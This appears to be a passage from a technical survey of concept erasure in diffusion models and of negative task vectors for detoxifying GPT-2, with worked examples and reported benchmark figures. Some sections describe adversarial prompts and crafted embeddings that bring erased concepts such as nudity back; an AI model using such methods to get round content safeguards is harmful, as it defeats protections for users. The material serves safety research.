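The first sum is small when the target's embedding produces what the substitute's embedding used to produce. The second is small when the preserved concepts produce what they always did. To find the minimum, one takes the derivative with respect to W, sets it to zero and collects the terms that contain W. The result is

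W = ( Σ over E of W₀c* cᵀ + Σ over P of W₀p pᵀ ) · ( Σ over E of c cᵀ + Σ over P of p pᵀ )⁻¹

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The left bracket pairs every listed embedding with the output it should have. The right bracket records how much the listed embeddings overlap, and its inverse corrects for that overlap. The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings together span every dimension of the embedding space, so the paper adds one artificial concept to preserve along each coordinate axis. The whole calculation takes less than a minute.

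### What happens to a neighbour

A case with two dimensions shows where the damage comes from. Suppose that W₀ is the identity matrix, so that every embedding passes through unchanged. The target is (1, 0), its substitute is (0, 1), and the developer also preserves (0, 1). The right bracket is then the identity, and the formula gives

W = [ 0 0 ; 1 1 ]

with the semicolon separating the two rows. This matrix meets both demands exactly. But a neighbouring concept at (0.6, 0.8), which is on neither list, lands at (0, 1.4). It has lost everything it had in common with the target, and its other component has grown from 0.8 to 1.4. If the target is Van Gogh and the neighbour Monet, a request for Monet now gives an exaggerated version of the substitute.

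The obvious remedy is to add the neighbour to the list of concepts to preserve. UCE then has three demands to meet with a matrix that can satisfy only two, so it spreads the error:

| Embedding | Before the edit | Neighbour not listed | Neighbour preserved too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| Preserved concept | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| Neighbour | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.30, 1.10) |

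The damage to the neighbour halves, but some of the target comes back and the preserved concept moves as well. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves more room to change one concept without moving others. Even so, *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) proves that UCE can move a concept on the preserve list by at least a fraction of the distance it moves the target, and that this fraction rises with the overlap between the two.

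Another weakness of the compromise in the last column is that its matrix is invertible, so some input must still produce the target's old output. That input is roughly (−12.7, 13.7), far from any of the three embeddings, but an attacker who can feed embeddings directly to the model could still use it. RECE (Gong and colleagues, 2024) extends UCE by looking for embeddings that bring the concept back and redirecting those too, over several rounds. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) found that, on ordinary prompts, Van Gogh's style appeared in 76% of the original model's pictures, 65% after UCE and 18% after RECE.

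UCE did much better in its own paper. On the ten object classes that Gandikota and colleagues used for ESD, a classifier recognised the erased object in an average of 2.6% of pictures, against 12.6% for ESD-u. For churches, the class on which ESD-u had done worst, the figure was only 8.4%. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%, even though the developers listed none of them as concepts to preserve. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test, however, golf balls remained recognisable in 56% of pictures after UCE, compared with 0.8% in the original paper, and accuracy on the other classes fell by an average of 6.7 points. Zhang and colleagues counted similar classes, such as cassette players and tape players, as one, but this can hardly explain the golf ball result.

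Artists' styles are more alike than golf balls and churches are, so the preserve list matters more when erasing them. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* erased some of 1,000 artists and preserved the rest. FID on everyday captions rose from 14.49 in the original model to 15.09 with 100 artists erased and 72.40 with 500 erased. UCE needs only names from its user, but even when erasing just ten artists, the developer had to list about 500 others to preserve to avoid changing styles that were on neither list.

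### Choosing the substitute

Kumari and colleagues advise choosing a substitute that includes the target or resembles it. For Grumpy Cat, both "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae" (the cat family) worked. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), a later study of their method, found that it worked less well when the target was far from its substitute.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested the choice of substitute systematically. They took 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. To map how erasing one concept affects the others, they erased one at a time and generated 500 pictures of every class. For each pair, they measured how much erasing one concept reduced the share of pictures in which a classifier put the other among its five best guesses.

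With an empty prompt as the substitute, erasing a concept mostly damaged closely related ones. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made the model worse at drawing other dogs but left nearly everything else intact. Erasing A could damage B more than erasing B damaged A. Two classes got worse whatever the target was: the oboe and the bell cote, a small structure that houses a church bell. The original model drew each of these recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others, so concepts that a model already draws unreliably may be the easiest to lose. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the same pattern, except that the vulnerable classes were the projector and the bell cote.

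For one target in each group, Bui and colleagues then compared seven substitutes: a synonym, two closely related concepts, the general category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

- Synonyms did the least damage but also erased the least. "Waste collection vehicle" still produces a garbage truck.
- Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt.
- Apart from synonyms, close relatives preserved the other classes best in all five groups, for instance when "English springer" became "Clumber spaniel" or "garbage truck" became "moving van".

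This fits the two-dimensional example, where the size of the edit depends on the distance between the target's old output and its new one. Redirecting the name to a closely related concept requires a smaller change to the weights, which disturbs other concepts less.

Since nobody can pick relatives by hand for a long list of targets, Bui and colleagues have the program search for them. Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), alternates between changing the substitute s to make the following quantity as large as possible and training the edited model to make it small:

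‖ε′(c) − ε(s)‖² + β · ‖ε′(s) − ε(s)‖²

Here ε′ is the edited model's noise prediction, ε is the original model's, and β sets the balance between the terms. The first term is large when the substitute's prediction differs from the target's, which rules out synonyms of the target. The second is large when the edit has disturbed the model's prediction for the substitute, which, according to the map, happens mostly with concepts closely related to the target. The substitute can be a mixture of several words, so it need not have a name.

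The map covers whole classes of object, but an erased concept also has narrower forms and attributes. SEE, a 2025 benchmark of side effects, therefore uses prompts that name objects at different levels of generality and add attributes such as colours. It showed that an erased object could return when the prompt used a narrower name or a more detailed description, and that a requested attribute could appear on something else in the picture. Related objects also disappear. Saha and colleagues show several methods that left the model unable to draw a tow truck after erasing the garbage truck.

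### Closed-form and training-free methods in 2026

Much of the work in 2026 is designed to protect neighbouring concepts without going back to training. *Empty SPACE* (2026), for example, repeats a UCE-like calculation until many of the new weights are zero. Three other methods directly address the overlap between a target concept and its neighbours.

**Double projections.** Zhang and colleagues make preservation a strict condition, whereas UCE treats it as one demand among several. The developer lists some safe concepts, and the substitute is the part of the target's embedding that a combination of them can reproduce. Of the changes to W that have no effect on the preserved embeddings, the program then picks the smallest one that sends the target to the substitute.

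In the two-dimensional example with the neighbour preserved, no such change exists, because the two preserved embeddings span the plane. In a space with more dimensions there usually is one, but it must be large when the target is nearly a combination of preserved concepts. A large change also alters concepts on neither list. Preservation is imperfect in practice, because the text encoder mixes each token with its position and with the other tokens in the prompt.

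Zhang and colleagues ran five methods on the ten object classes with Stable Diffusion 1.4. These are the results for four of them:

| Method | Erased object still recognised | Loss of accuracy on other classes | Time per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points | 11.2 minutes |
| AGE | 9.6% | 5.6 points | 91.4 minutes |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points | 7.2 seconds |
| Double projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points | 7.4 seconds |

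**PARSE.** Saha and colleagues argue that developers choose the wrong concepts to erase and to keep, because they pick them by hand, ask a language model for a list, or rely on how well CLIP matches images with text. PARSE instead goes through the model's whole vocabulary and records how each token shifts the noise prediction away from the unprompted one, the same difference that ESD reverses. Tokens whose shift resembles the target's become candidates for erasure. PARSE then drops a candidate if CLIP does not consistently detect the target in images generated from it. When erasing "apple", for instance, PARSE keeps the concept "fruit".

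PARSE takes the directions of the remaining candidates, subtracts whatever they share with the concepts to keep, and removes the rest from the values in the cross-attention layers. Finally, it searches for artificial words that still make the model generate the target and removes their directions too, unless these overlap too much with the concepts to keep. This last step needs example pictures of the target, which the original model could presumably generate.

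On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of pictures showing nudity on direct prompts fell from 65.2% to 2.1%. The share showing the erased concept fell to zero for Van Gogh's style and for garbage trucks, and FID on everyday captions barely changed. Most of the reduction came from the choice of tokens. With the protective projection alone, 92% of the requested garbage trucks still appeared, and adding the vocabulary search reduced this to 4%. Indexing the vocabulary takes about five hours on a group of large processors but is done only once per model. Each erasure then takes about 11 minutes.

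**CARE.** Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, leave the weights alone and change the values while the model is generating a picture. They build on AdaVD, a method from 2025 that subtracts from each value the part that points in the target's direction t. CARE bends that direction away from what the target shares with a few retained concepts, six by default:

d = ( BᵀB / M + γI )⁻¹ t

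The rows of B are the values of the M retained concepts, I is the identity matrix, and γ sets the balance. When γ is very large, d points the same way as t and CARE does the same as AdaVD. With the target at (1, 0), the neighbour at (0.6, 0.8) as the only retained concept and γ = 0.5, full subtraction with CARE moves the neighbour to about (0.38, 0.89), whereas AdaVD would move it to (0, 0.8). But CARE leaves the target at about (0.15, 0.36) instead of removing it completely.

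On Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing the actor Bruce Lee lowered the CLIP score between his name and the pictures from 30.77 to 18.42, compared with 20.67 for AdaVD. It also degraded pictures of Tom Cruise less than AdaVD did, with an FID of 5.89 against 13.11. Results were weaker with several targets. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, the CLIP score for Mickey was 22.55, against 19.93 with AdaVD.

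They also found that the target's closest neighbours are the wrong concepts to retain. For Bruce Lee, retaining a set of related people gave a score of 22.88, compared with 17.19 for a set chosen without regard to him, and preservation was also worse. Protecting concepts that resemble the target too closely also protects the target. Like Safe Latent Diffusion, CARE is a step that anyone running the model can skip.

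Of the three, only double projections has results on a newer generator, FLUX. Zhang and colleagues could not run ESD on FLUX because it learns a direction from noise to picture instead of a noise prediction. They could still use UCE and their own method, which need only a matrix that acts on text. They edited FLUX's embedding layers rather than its attention layers. The erased object remained recognisable in 23.9% of pictures after UCE and in 1.0% after double projections, with losses of 2.2 and 0.6 points on the other classes. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) also uses UCE as a baseline because UCE doesn't depend on a particular architecture. Saha and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

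### Concepts with no obvious opposite

The broader category is a reasonable substitute for a cat or a painter, but it is much less clear what should replace "nudity". UCE uses the empty prompt, so the word adds nothing and the rest of the prompt determines the picture. This does little to prevent nudity that comes from other words. By the paper's count, UCE reduced nudity on the I2P prompts by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u.

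Going by the map, the best substitute is a close relative, which for nudity might be "swimwear" or "a clothed person". "Swimwear" would probably change the model least, but a company that makes a picture generator for children may not want it. "A clothed person" would add a person to pictures that don't need one. We can't choose between them from Bui and colleagues' measurements. Erasing nudity hardly affected their 25 classes, but these are things such as dogs, trucks and trombones, and include no bathers, underwear or anatomical drawings.

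Violence is harder because the right substitute depends on the scene. A riot might become a peaceful crowd and a gunfight two people talking, but UCE maps the embedding of "violence" to a single output, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. Kumari and colleagues avoided the problem for one combination, "kids with guns", by using "kids" as the substitute and continuing to train the model on kids and guns separately. The match between the pictures and the word "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52, while the match with "kids" barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. This works because a developer can delete the words for the unwanted part from the prompt.

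With AGE and double projections, the developer doesn't have to name an opposite, because the program builds the substitute from other concepts. Someone still has to decide which concepts the program may use, and a mixture that suits a riot may make no sense for a gunfight. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons cover objects and painters, for which a sensible substitute is easy to find.

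## Violence and hate, which no single word covers

ESD and the redirection methods all start from the name of the concept to be erased. "Golf ball" covers nearly everything people mean by it, but a user can ask for a gunfight or a riot without typing "violence". Hate is tied even less closely to its name, since a caricature or a painted symbol can express it and few people who want such a picture would put "hate" in the prompt.

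### Steering away from a written list

One remedy is a longer description. Schramowski and colleagues wrote a list of 20 terms, among them "hate", "violence", "weapons", "blood" and "cruelty", taking their lead from the content policies of image generators such as DALL-E. Their method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), gives the whole list to the model as a single prompt, S, and steers away from it during generation. At each step the network makes three noise predictions: without a prompt, with the user's prompt c, and with S. The program combines them as follows:

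ε̃ = ε(xₜ, t) + α · [ ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, t) − γ ]

γ = μ · [ ε(xₜ, S, t) − ε(xₜ, t) ]

Without γ, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. With it, the program subtracts what the list adds to the unprompted prediction, multiplied by a factor μ. It computes μ separately for every number in the prediction:

μ = min( 1, k · |ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, S, t)| ) where ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, S, t) < h, and 0 elsewhere

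The threshold h determines where the program intervenes, and the scale k how strongly. (The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the accompanying text describes a factor that stops at 1.)

Suppose that at one point in the picture the model predicts 0.2 without a prompt, 0.5 with the user's prompt and 0.6 with the list. At the medium setting, h is 0.01 and k is 1,000. The difference, 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, is below h, so μ is 1 and γ is 0.4. With a guidance scale of 7.5, the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55, compared with 2.45 without the correction. If the prediction with the list were 0.3, the difference would be 0.2 and the program would not correct that point. At the maximum setting, it would, because h is 1.

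Two further parameters protect the rest of the picture. The first sets a warm-up period in which the program makes no correction, so that the model can establish the composition first. The medium setting uses 10 warm-up steps out of about 50, and the maximum setting uses none. The second is a momentum term, which strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way and helps with unsafe content that fills much of the picture.

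The weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters, but removing severe injuries requires a stronger one. Quality scores worsen somewhat, with FID on everyday captions rising from 14.43 to 16.90 at the medium setting and 18.76 at the maximum. But when Schramowski and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures made with and without SLD, the viewers judged the SLD picture equal or better in over 60% of cases at every setting.

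### Results by category

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD on the same seven categories of I2P prompts. They erased "nudity" from one copy of the model and Schramowski's whole list from another, using ESD-u at η = 1 both times. The table gives the share of pictures that automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate.

| Prompt category | Original model | SLD, medium | SLD, maximum | ESD, "nudity" | ESD, whole list |
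|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40% | 20% | 9% | 25% | 17% |
| Harassment | 34% | 17% | 9% | 16% | 16% |
| Violence | 43% | 23% | 14% | 37% | 24% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 16% | 7% | 32% | 22% |
| Sexual | 35% | 14% | 6% | 16% | 17% |
| Shocking | 52% | 30% | 13% | 41% | 16% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 14% | 6% | 29% | 22% |

Erasing "nudity" cut the number of flagged pictures by more than half on sexual prompts but only by about a seventh on violent ones. Erasing the whole list worked better on violent prompts, with a 44% cut, and about as well on sexual ones. Erasing "nudity" more strongly, at η = 10, also lowered the flagged share on violent prompts, to 26%, but at that setting ESD lost a third of its accuracy on ordinary objects.

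Gandikota and colleagues say that ESD with the list outperforms medium SLD in every category. That claim seems to concern detected nudity, because in the figures above SLD is ahead in four categories and ESD in three. The figures for the original model and SLD are identical to those Schramowski and colleagues published, so Gandikota and colleagues probably reused them instead of repeating the test.

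The result for SLD may also overstate how well the list works, because 14 of the list's 20 terms are among the keywords that Schramowski and colleagues used to search for the I2P prompts. The test therefore covers the kinds of harm that the list names, and a form of violence that nobody thought to include would be missing from both.

Averages also don't show how the worst prompts perform. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that if a user tries 25 violent prompts, 89% of the original model's pictures for the worst prompt will be flagged, compared with 68% at SLD's maximum setting. They attribute many of the flags that remain under SLD to false alarms, which matter more when looking for the worst of many prompts.

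Filtering the training data for one kind of harm did little to reduce the others. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual pictures from its training data, and 29% of the pictures it produced on sexual prompts were flagged, down from 35% in version 1.4. The share rose from 43% to 44% on violent prompts and from 40% to 44% on hateful ones.

Few papers report violence or hate separately from nudity. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) generated pictures from all 4,703 I2P prompts, including the violent and racist ones, but counted only exposed body parts. One recent exception, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, claims better erasure than other training-free methods across all seven I2P categories. Cai and colleagues also report violence separately. Their 6.3% for ESD on violent prompts is far below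 both ESD figures in the table, though the prompts and the detector differ. With so few results and such large gaps between them, it is unclear how well ESD erases violence.

### What the classifiers count

The table's percentages come from two classifiers, and a picture counts if either one flags it. NudeNet detects nudity. Everything else depends on Q16, which Schramowski developed with two co-authors. They trained it on SMID, a set of images that people in the United States had rated from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"). Q16 was trained to flag images with an average rating below 2.5.

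The row for violence shows how often prompts filed under violence led to pictures that either classifier flagged for any reason, since Q16 does not detect violence or hate specifically. That may explain why erasing "nudity" cut the flagged pictures on hate prompts by more than a third, because some of those pictures presumably contained naked bodies. The "hate" category is based on a single search term, "hate".

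Moral ratings also measure violence only roughly. A boxing match is violent, but many people would not call it blameworthy. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement. If half the raters gave an image a 1 and the other half gave it a 4, the average would be 2.5 and Q16 would learn to let the image pass. Raters from another country might rate the same images differently, and Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that ideas of what is inappropriate differ between cultures and change over time.

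They also warn that Q16 flags some harmless pictures, and estimate its false alarm rate as roughly the share it still flags under SLD's maximum setting, which is 14% for violence. Subtracting 14 percentage points from each figure leaves 29% for the original model and 10% for ESD with the whole list, a reduction of about two thirds instead of 44%. But this estimate assumes that most of the pictures Q16 still flagged at the maximum setting were harmless. If some were violent, the correction is too large.

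Errors also occur in the other direction. According to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Q16 and NudeNet often pass pictures that have collapsed into meaningless noise. The paper replaces their yes-or-no verdict with a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input and labels each picture safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or not relevant to the prompt. This catches collapsed pictures, but the label still depends on what the model learned to classify as violent.

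It is unclear how far such detectors agree. I2P includes scores from three of them, but the category results report only the combined output of Q16 and NudeNet. Schramowski and colleagues left out Stable Diffusion's built-in filter because it raised too many false alarms, so at least one detector differed considerably from their own judgement. Two detectors disagreed widely on nudity, but none of the studies described here compares detectors on violence or hate, where the boundary is less clear and the disagreement could well be larger.

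### One word and its relatives

A list helps only with the terms that somebody puts on it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, ask whether a single prompt can be enough to remove a concept. They erased "nudity" with ESD and examined four related words: "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". As a measure of a word's place in the model, they took the noise prediction at the step where the picture is still pure noise. With ε₀ for the original model and ε for the edited one, they defined three distances between words a and b:

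- d₀ = ‖ε₀(a) − ε₀(b)‖² measures how far apart the two words are in the original model.
- d₁ = ‖ε(a) − ε₀(b)‖² compares the edited model's response to one word with the original model's response to the other. With the same word in both places, it shows how far the edit has moved that word.
- d₂ = ‖ε(a) − ε(b*)‖² is a distance within the edited model. Here b* is an adversarial prompt, an input that an attacker has optimised so that the edited model responds as the original did to b.

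In the original model, "nudity" and "naked" were close together, while "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were much further away. Erasing "nudity" clearly increased d₁ for the first two words but changed it little for the other three. All the d₂ distances stayed small, so adversarial prompts could still get close to all five words.

A short calculation shows why training on one word gives no guarantee for the rest. Let Δ be the squared distance, in the original model, between the prediction for "nudity" and the target towards which the training moves it. If training reduces the remaining squared gap to δ, the prediction for "nudity" must have moved by a squared distance of at least

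(√Δ − √δ)²

For example, if Δ = 9 and δ = 1, it has moved by at least 4. This bound applies only to the word used in training, so another word, such as "erotic", may have moved just as far or hardly at all.

Li and colleagues took prompts from a published attack on erased models. After erasure with ESD, 20% of these prompts still produced nudity in their original form, and 76% did so after the attacker optimised them. AdvUnlearn, a method that trains on adversarial prompts, reduced these figures only to 15% and 65%.

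Their explanation is that "nudity" lies some way from the centre of the group of related words, so that an edit aimed at it leaves much of the concept in place. They therefore have the program search for a better representative. It starts from a random embedding c′ and adjusts it in ten small steps to reduce

‖ε₀(c′) − ε(c)‖² + ‖ε₀(c′) − ε₀(c)‖²

where c is the erased name. The search keeps c′ close both to what the name originally meant to the model and to what it means after the edit so far. ESD then trains the name's prediction to steer away from c′ instead of from the name itself. With this change, 6% of the prompts produced nudity before optimisation and 26% afterwards. For AdvUnlearn, the same change brought the figures down to 1.4% and 5.6%. The full method, AEGIS, also pulls the weights back towards their original values, but drops the part of that pull that would undo the erasure.

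These are large improvements for a method that still needs only the concept's name. The explanation is less certain than the result, because Li and colleagues present the semantic centre as a hypothesis. "Impure" is also an odd choice of related word. It can describe water or a metal, and an edit that erases nudity should not affect those meanings, so a small change to "impure" may mean the edit is precise.

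Violence would be a harder test than nudity. Nudity has a near-synonym in "naked", and all five words can lead to the same kind of picture. A riot and a gunfight, however, may have no common centre that an embedding could represent, in which case c′ will end up near some forms of violence and far from others.

### Twenty prompts in place of one

Pham and colleagues added random noise to the embedding of "nudity" and generated pictures with unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detector flagged 100 pictures with no noise, 91 at a noise ratio of 0.3, 48 at 0.5 and 4 at 0.8. Results for "church" were similar. Many embeddings that match no exact wording can therefore produce a concept, and editing the embedding of its name may leave nearby embeddings still able to produce it.

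Their remedy, Diversified Unlearning, trains on the name in many settings. A language model writes the settings, and the developer keeps only prompts for which a recogniser confirms that the original model draws the concept. To erase Barack Obama with "a man" as the substitute, the program pairs "Barack Obama waving" with "a man waving". Let k be such a setting, c the target and s the substitute. Training then shrinks

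‖ε′(k + c) − ε(k + s)‖²

averaged over about 20 settings, where ε′ is the edited model's prediction and ε the original's. Because the setting is the same on both sides, the training has no reason to change how the model draws waving.

For nudity, the prompts combine the word with a subject, as in "nudity man" or "nudity portrait". On I2P, this reduced the number of exposed body parts detected from 377 to 212 after ESD and from 253 to 196 after UCE, compared with 743 for the original model. The new prompts may not account for the whole difference, since the diversified versions also trained the cross-attention layers, while earlier work usually trained the other layers. But that change probably isn't behind the gain, because training only the cross-attention layers had done worse in Gandikota and colleagues' comparison.

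The remedy is limited because every training prompt still contains the name. Pham and colleagues erased the video game character Mario with five methods, including two other fine-tuning methods, AP and ACE. They then prompted for him by name and by describing a short Italian plumber with a red hat, a moustache and blue overalls. A vision-language model scored how closely the pictures resembled Mario, with 100 for a perfect match.

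| Method | Prompt with the name: before → after the remedy | Description without the name: before → after the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.6 → 8.4 | 77.3 → 84.6 |
| ESD | 9.8 → 0.5 | 48.5 → 59.1 |
| AP | 6.1 → 3.3 | 38.1 → 33.8 |
| AGE | 7.4 → 3.9 | 15.4 → 9.4 |
| ACE | 0 → 0 | 1.4 → 5.3 |

With the bare name, the remedy helped every method that had room to improve, but with the description it made three of the five worse. Users who want a violent picture often describe one this way, so the right-hand column better indicates how well the remedy would work for violence. Pham and colleagues did not test violence or hate separately.

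Training on settings can weaken the erasure of the plain name. When ESD erased five kinds of object at once, the object was missing from a classifier's top five guesses in 93% of pictures made from simple prompts. Training on settings lowered this to 69%, but raised the figure from 64% to 86% for prompts that placed the object in a scene.

The explanation for UCE is doubtful as well. UCE has no noise predictions to train on, so Pham and colleagues mix the target's embedding with a 0.1% share of embeddings for related words. When they erased ten celebrities, this lowered the resemblance score from 4.5 to 2.8. Mixing in random noise instead gave almost the same score, 2.9, and preserved other celebrities better, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from describing the concept more fully.

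Settings also have to suit the concept. Pham and colleagues found only small gains for the style of the painter Kelly McKernan, possibly because their prompts included subjects she never painted, such as a fox with a bushy tail. For violence, someone would first have to decide whether a boxing ring or a battlefield counts as a setting for it, and the recogniser that checks the prompts would have to be able to detect violence.

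### Defining violence by examples

The opposite approach is to show the program what to avoid. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* presents EBSG, a method in which the developer prepares a pack of examples divided into families. For violence, these might be blood, brutal actions and weapons. Each entry has an unsafe keyword, a picture that shows it and a safe counterpart. In a pack for sexual content, "naked body" is paired with "clothed person".

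Like SLD, EBSG leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model generates a picture. It works in three stages:

1. The program compares two directions: how the user's prompt shifts the noise prediction and how the unsafe concept shifts it. It measures the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Once the cosine passes a threshold, the intervention stays on for the rest of the process.
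2. For each family, it looks for the parts of the picture that match the keywords or the example pictures. Where several families match the same spot, the best match takes it.
3. In each region, it adds the shift produced by the safe counterpart and subtracts the shift produced by the unsafe keywords.

The correction in the last stage is

s · Σ over families of M · ( d_safe − d_unsafe )

where M marks a family's region, s sets the strength, and the two d terms are the shifts. Suppose that at some point in a region assigned to weapons, the safe counterpart shifts the prediction by 0.1 and the weapon keywords by 0.4. At a strength of 1, the program lowers the prediction there by 0.3. A weapon and a bloodstain in the same picture thus get different corrections, whereas SLD uses one prompt for everything. This also gives violence what it lacked under the redirection methods, a substitute that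 depends on what is in the scene.

Despite the method's name, the pictures only help to find the regions. The keywords determine when the program intervenes and in which direction it pushes. Pictures are most useful when the prompt avoids unsafe words. For example, the prompt "A dark exchange in an alley" can produce a recognisable drug deal, and an example picture of one may help the program find it.

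The paper reports that packs made from coarse labels alone remain effective, as do packs that a language model prepares with minimal curation. The examples are therefore unlikely to explain the gains over name-only methods. Much of the benefit may come from dividing the concept and giving each part its own safe counterpart, which a developer could do entirely in words.

EBSG needs some data, though much less than ordinary unlearning. A developer could collect or generate the pictures it uses as behaviour examples. Choosing them is harder, because the pack effectively defines the concept. A pack with blood, brutal actions and weapons may miss a threatening crowd. A developer preparing one for hate would have to decide which symbols and caricatures to include, and whether a history textbook may still show them.

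## Subtracting toxicity from language models with a negative task vector

Task arithmetic can use examples of unwanted behaviour to reduce that behaviour in a language model. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the examples, then subtracts the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original model's weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) introduced the method and used it to make OpenAI's GPT-2 language models less toxic.

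### The task vector and its negative

Let θ₀ be the weights of the original model and θ₁ those of the copy after fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour. The task vector is

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

and the edited model has the weights

θ₀ − λτ

where λ is the edit strength. Adding τ in full would turn the original into the badly behaved copy, and subtracting it moves the weights equally far the other way. The subtraction handles each weight separately, so both models must have the same architecture, and the edited model is neither larger nor slower than the original. The developer can also try several values of λ without further training.

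Suppose a model has only two weights, (1.0, 2.0), and training on abusive comments changes them to (1.4, 1.9). The task vector is (0.4, −0.1), and with λ = 1 the edited model has the weights (0.6, 2.1). Suppose also that the model chooses between two possible next words by computing a score s from its weights and giving the first word a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The score depends on the text so far, and here are three cases:

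| First word | Score | Original | Abusive copy | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult, after a hostile remark | 2w₁ − 2w₂ | 12% | 27% | 5% |
| The right word in an encyclopaedia article | 0.25w₁ + w₂ | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| "Breast", in a question about cancer | 2w₁ | 88% | 94% | 77% |

The insult's score rises by 1 in the abusive copy and falls by 1 in the edited model. The encyclopaedia article is unaffected because the changes in the two weights cancel out. The edited model does worse on the question about cancer because the abusive comments made words for body parts more likely, and the subtraction makes those words less likely in every context.

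### Why subtraction might lower toxicity

A real model's output depends on its weights in a far more complicated way, but over a short distance a straight line can approximate it. Let L(θ) be the model's error on the toxic comments, meaning the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each token. The first-order expansion of L around the original weights is

L(θ₀ + λτ) ≈ L(θ₀) + λ · τᵀ∇L(θ₀)

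Here ∇L(θ₀) lists how fast the error rises with each weight, and τᵀ∇L(θ₀) is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of τ. Training on the toxic comments lowered the error, so this sum should be negative. If it is −0.5, subtracting λτ raises the error on those comments by about 0.5λ, so the edited model gives them a lower probability than the original did.

One of the three assumptions behind this argument is that the change is small. The next term of the expansion grows with λ² and has the same sign whether the vector is added or subtracted, so a strong subtraction no longer has the opposite effect to training.

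Another is that τ does not affect other text. By the same formula, the error on ordinary text stays the same only if τᵀ∇L is zero for that text, meaning that τ is orthogonal to its gradient. In the two-weight model, the encyclopaedia article meets this condition, since 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 1 = 0, but the question about cancer does not, since 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

Finally, L concerns only the comments that the developer collected. A model could give those comments a lower probability and still be abusive using different words.

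The expansion also shows how subtraction relates to gradient ascent, the simplest way of making a model forget. If fine-tuning were one small step of plain gradient descent, subtracting τ would be exactly one step of gradient ascent. Over many steps the two methods diverge. Gradient ascent recalculates its direction after every step, and the error it raises has no upper limit, so it can keep moving the weights further away. Training the abusive copy slows down by itself because it lowers an error that cannot fall below zero, and the developer can then decide how much of the change to subtract.

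### The experiment on GPT-2

Ilharco and colleagues took their examples of toxic behaviour from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity scores between 0 and 1. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large for five passes over the comments that scored above 0.8. They then tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the largest one that left the model's perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, within 0.5 of the original model's.

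To test the edited model, they had it write 1,000 texts after the opening "I don't care if this is controversial", which they chose to provoke toxic replies. Detoxify, an automatic classifier that Laura Hanu and the company Unitary released in 2020, scored the results. For comparison, Ilharco and colleagues tested three other changes to the model:

- gradient ascent on toxic comments
- ordinary fine-tuning on Civil Comments with a toxicity score below 0.2
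- a random vector of the same size as the task vector

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Average toxicity score | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Negative task vector | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.45 | above 10¹⁰ |

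The random vector had no measurable effect, so the improvement comes from the direction of the change and not just its size. Training on non-toxic comments also reduced toxicity, but less than subtracting the task vector did, and it raised perplexity more.

Gradient ascent destroyed the model, raising its perplexity above ten billion. A model that gave equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 50,000. The 0.0% means only that the classifier did not label the resulting gibberish as toxic. The average toxicity score of 0.45 is odd alongside a toxic rate of 0.0%. The gibberish may have scored just below the threshold, or the figure may be a misprint, since the average was 0.00 when Ilharco and colleagues repeated the test on two smaller versions of GPT-2.

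The comparison is also unfair to gradient ascent, because Ilharco and colleagues adjusted the strength of only the task vector to protect perplexity. In separate tests on image classifiers, they moved the original weights only part of the way towards the weights gradient ascent produced. This balanced forgetting and accuracy even better than the negative task vector did. They did not report the same test for toxicity.

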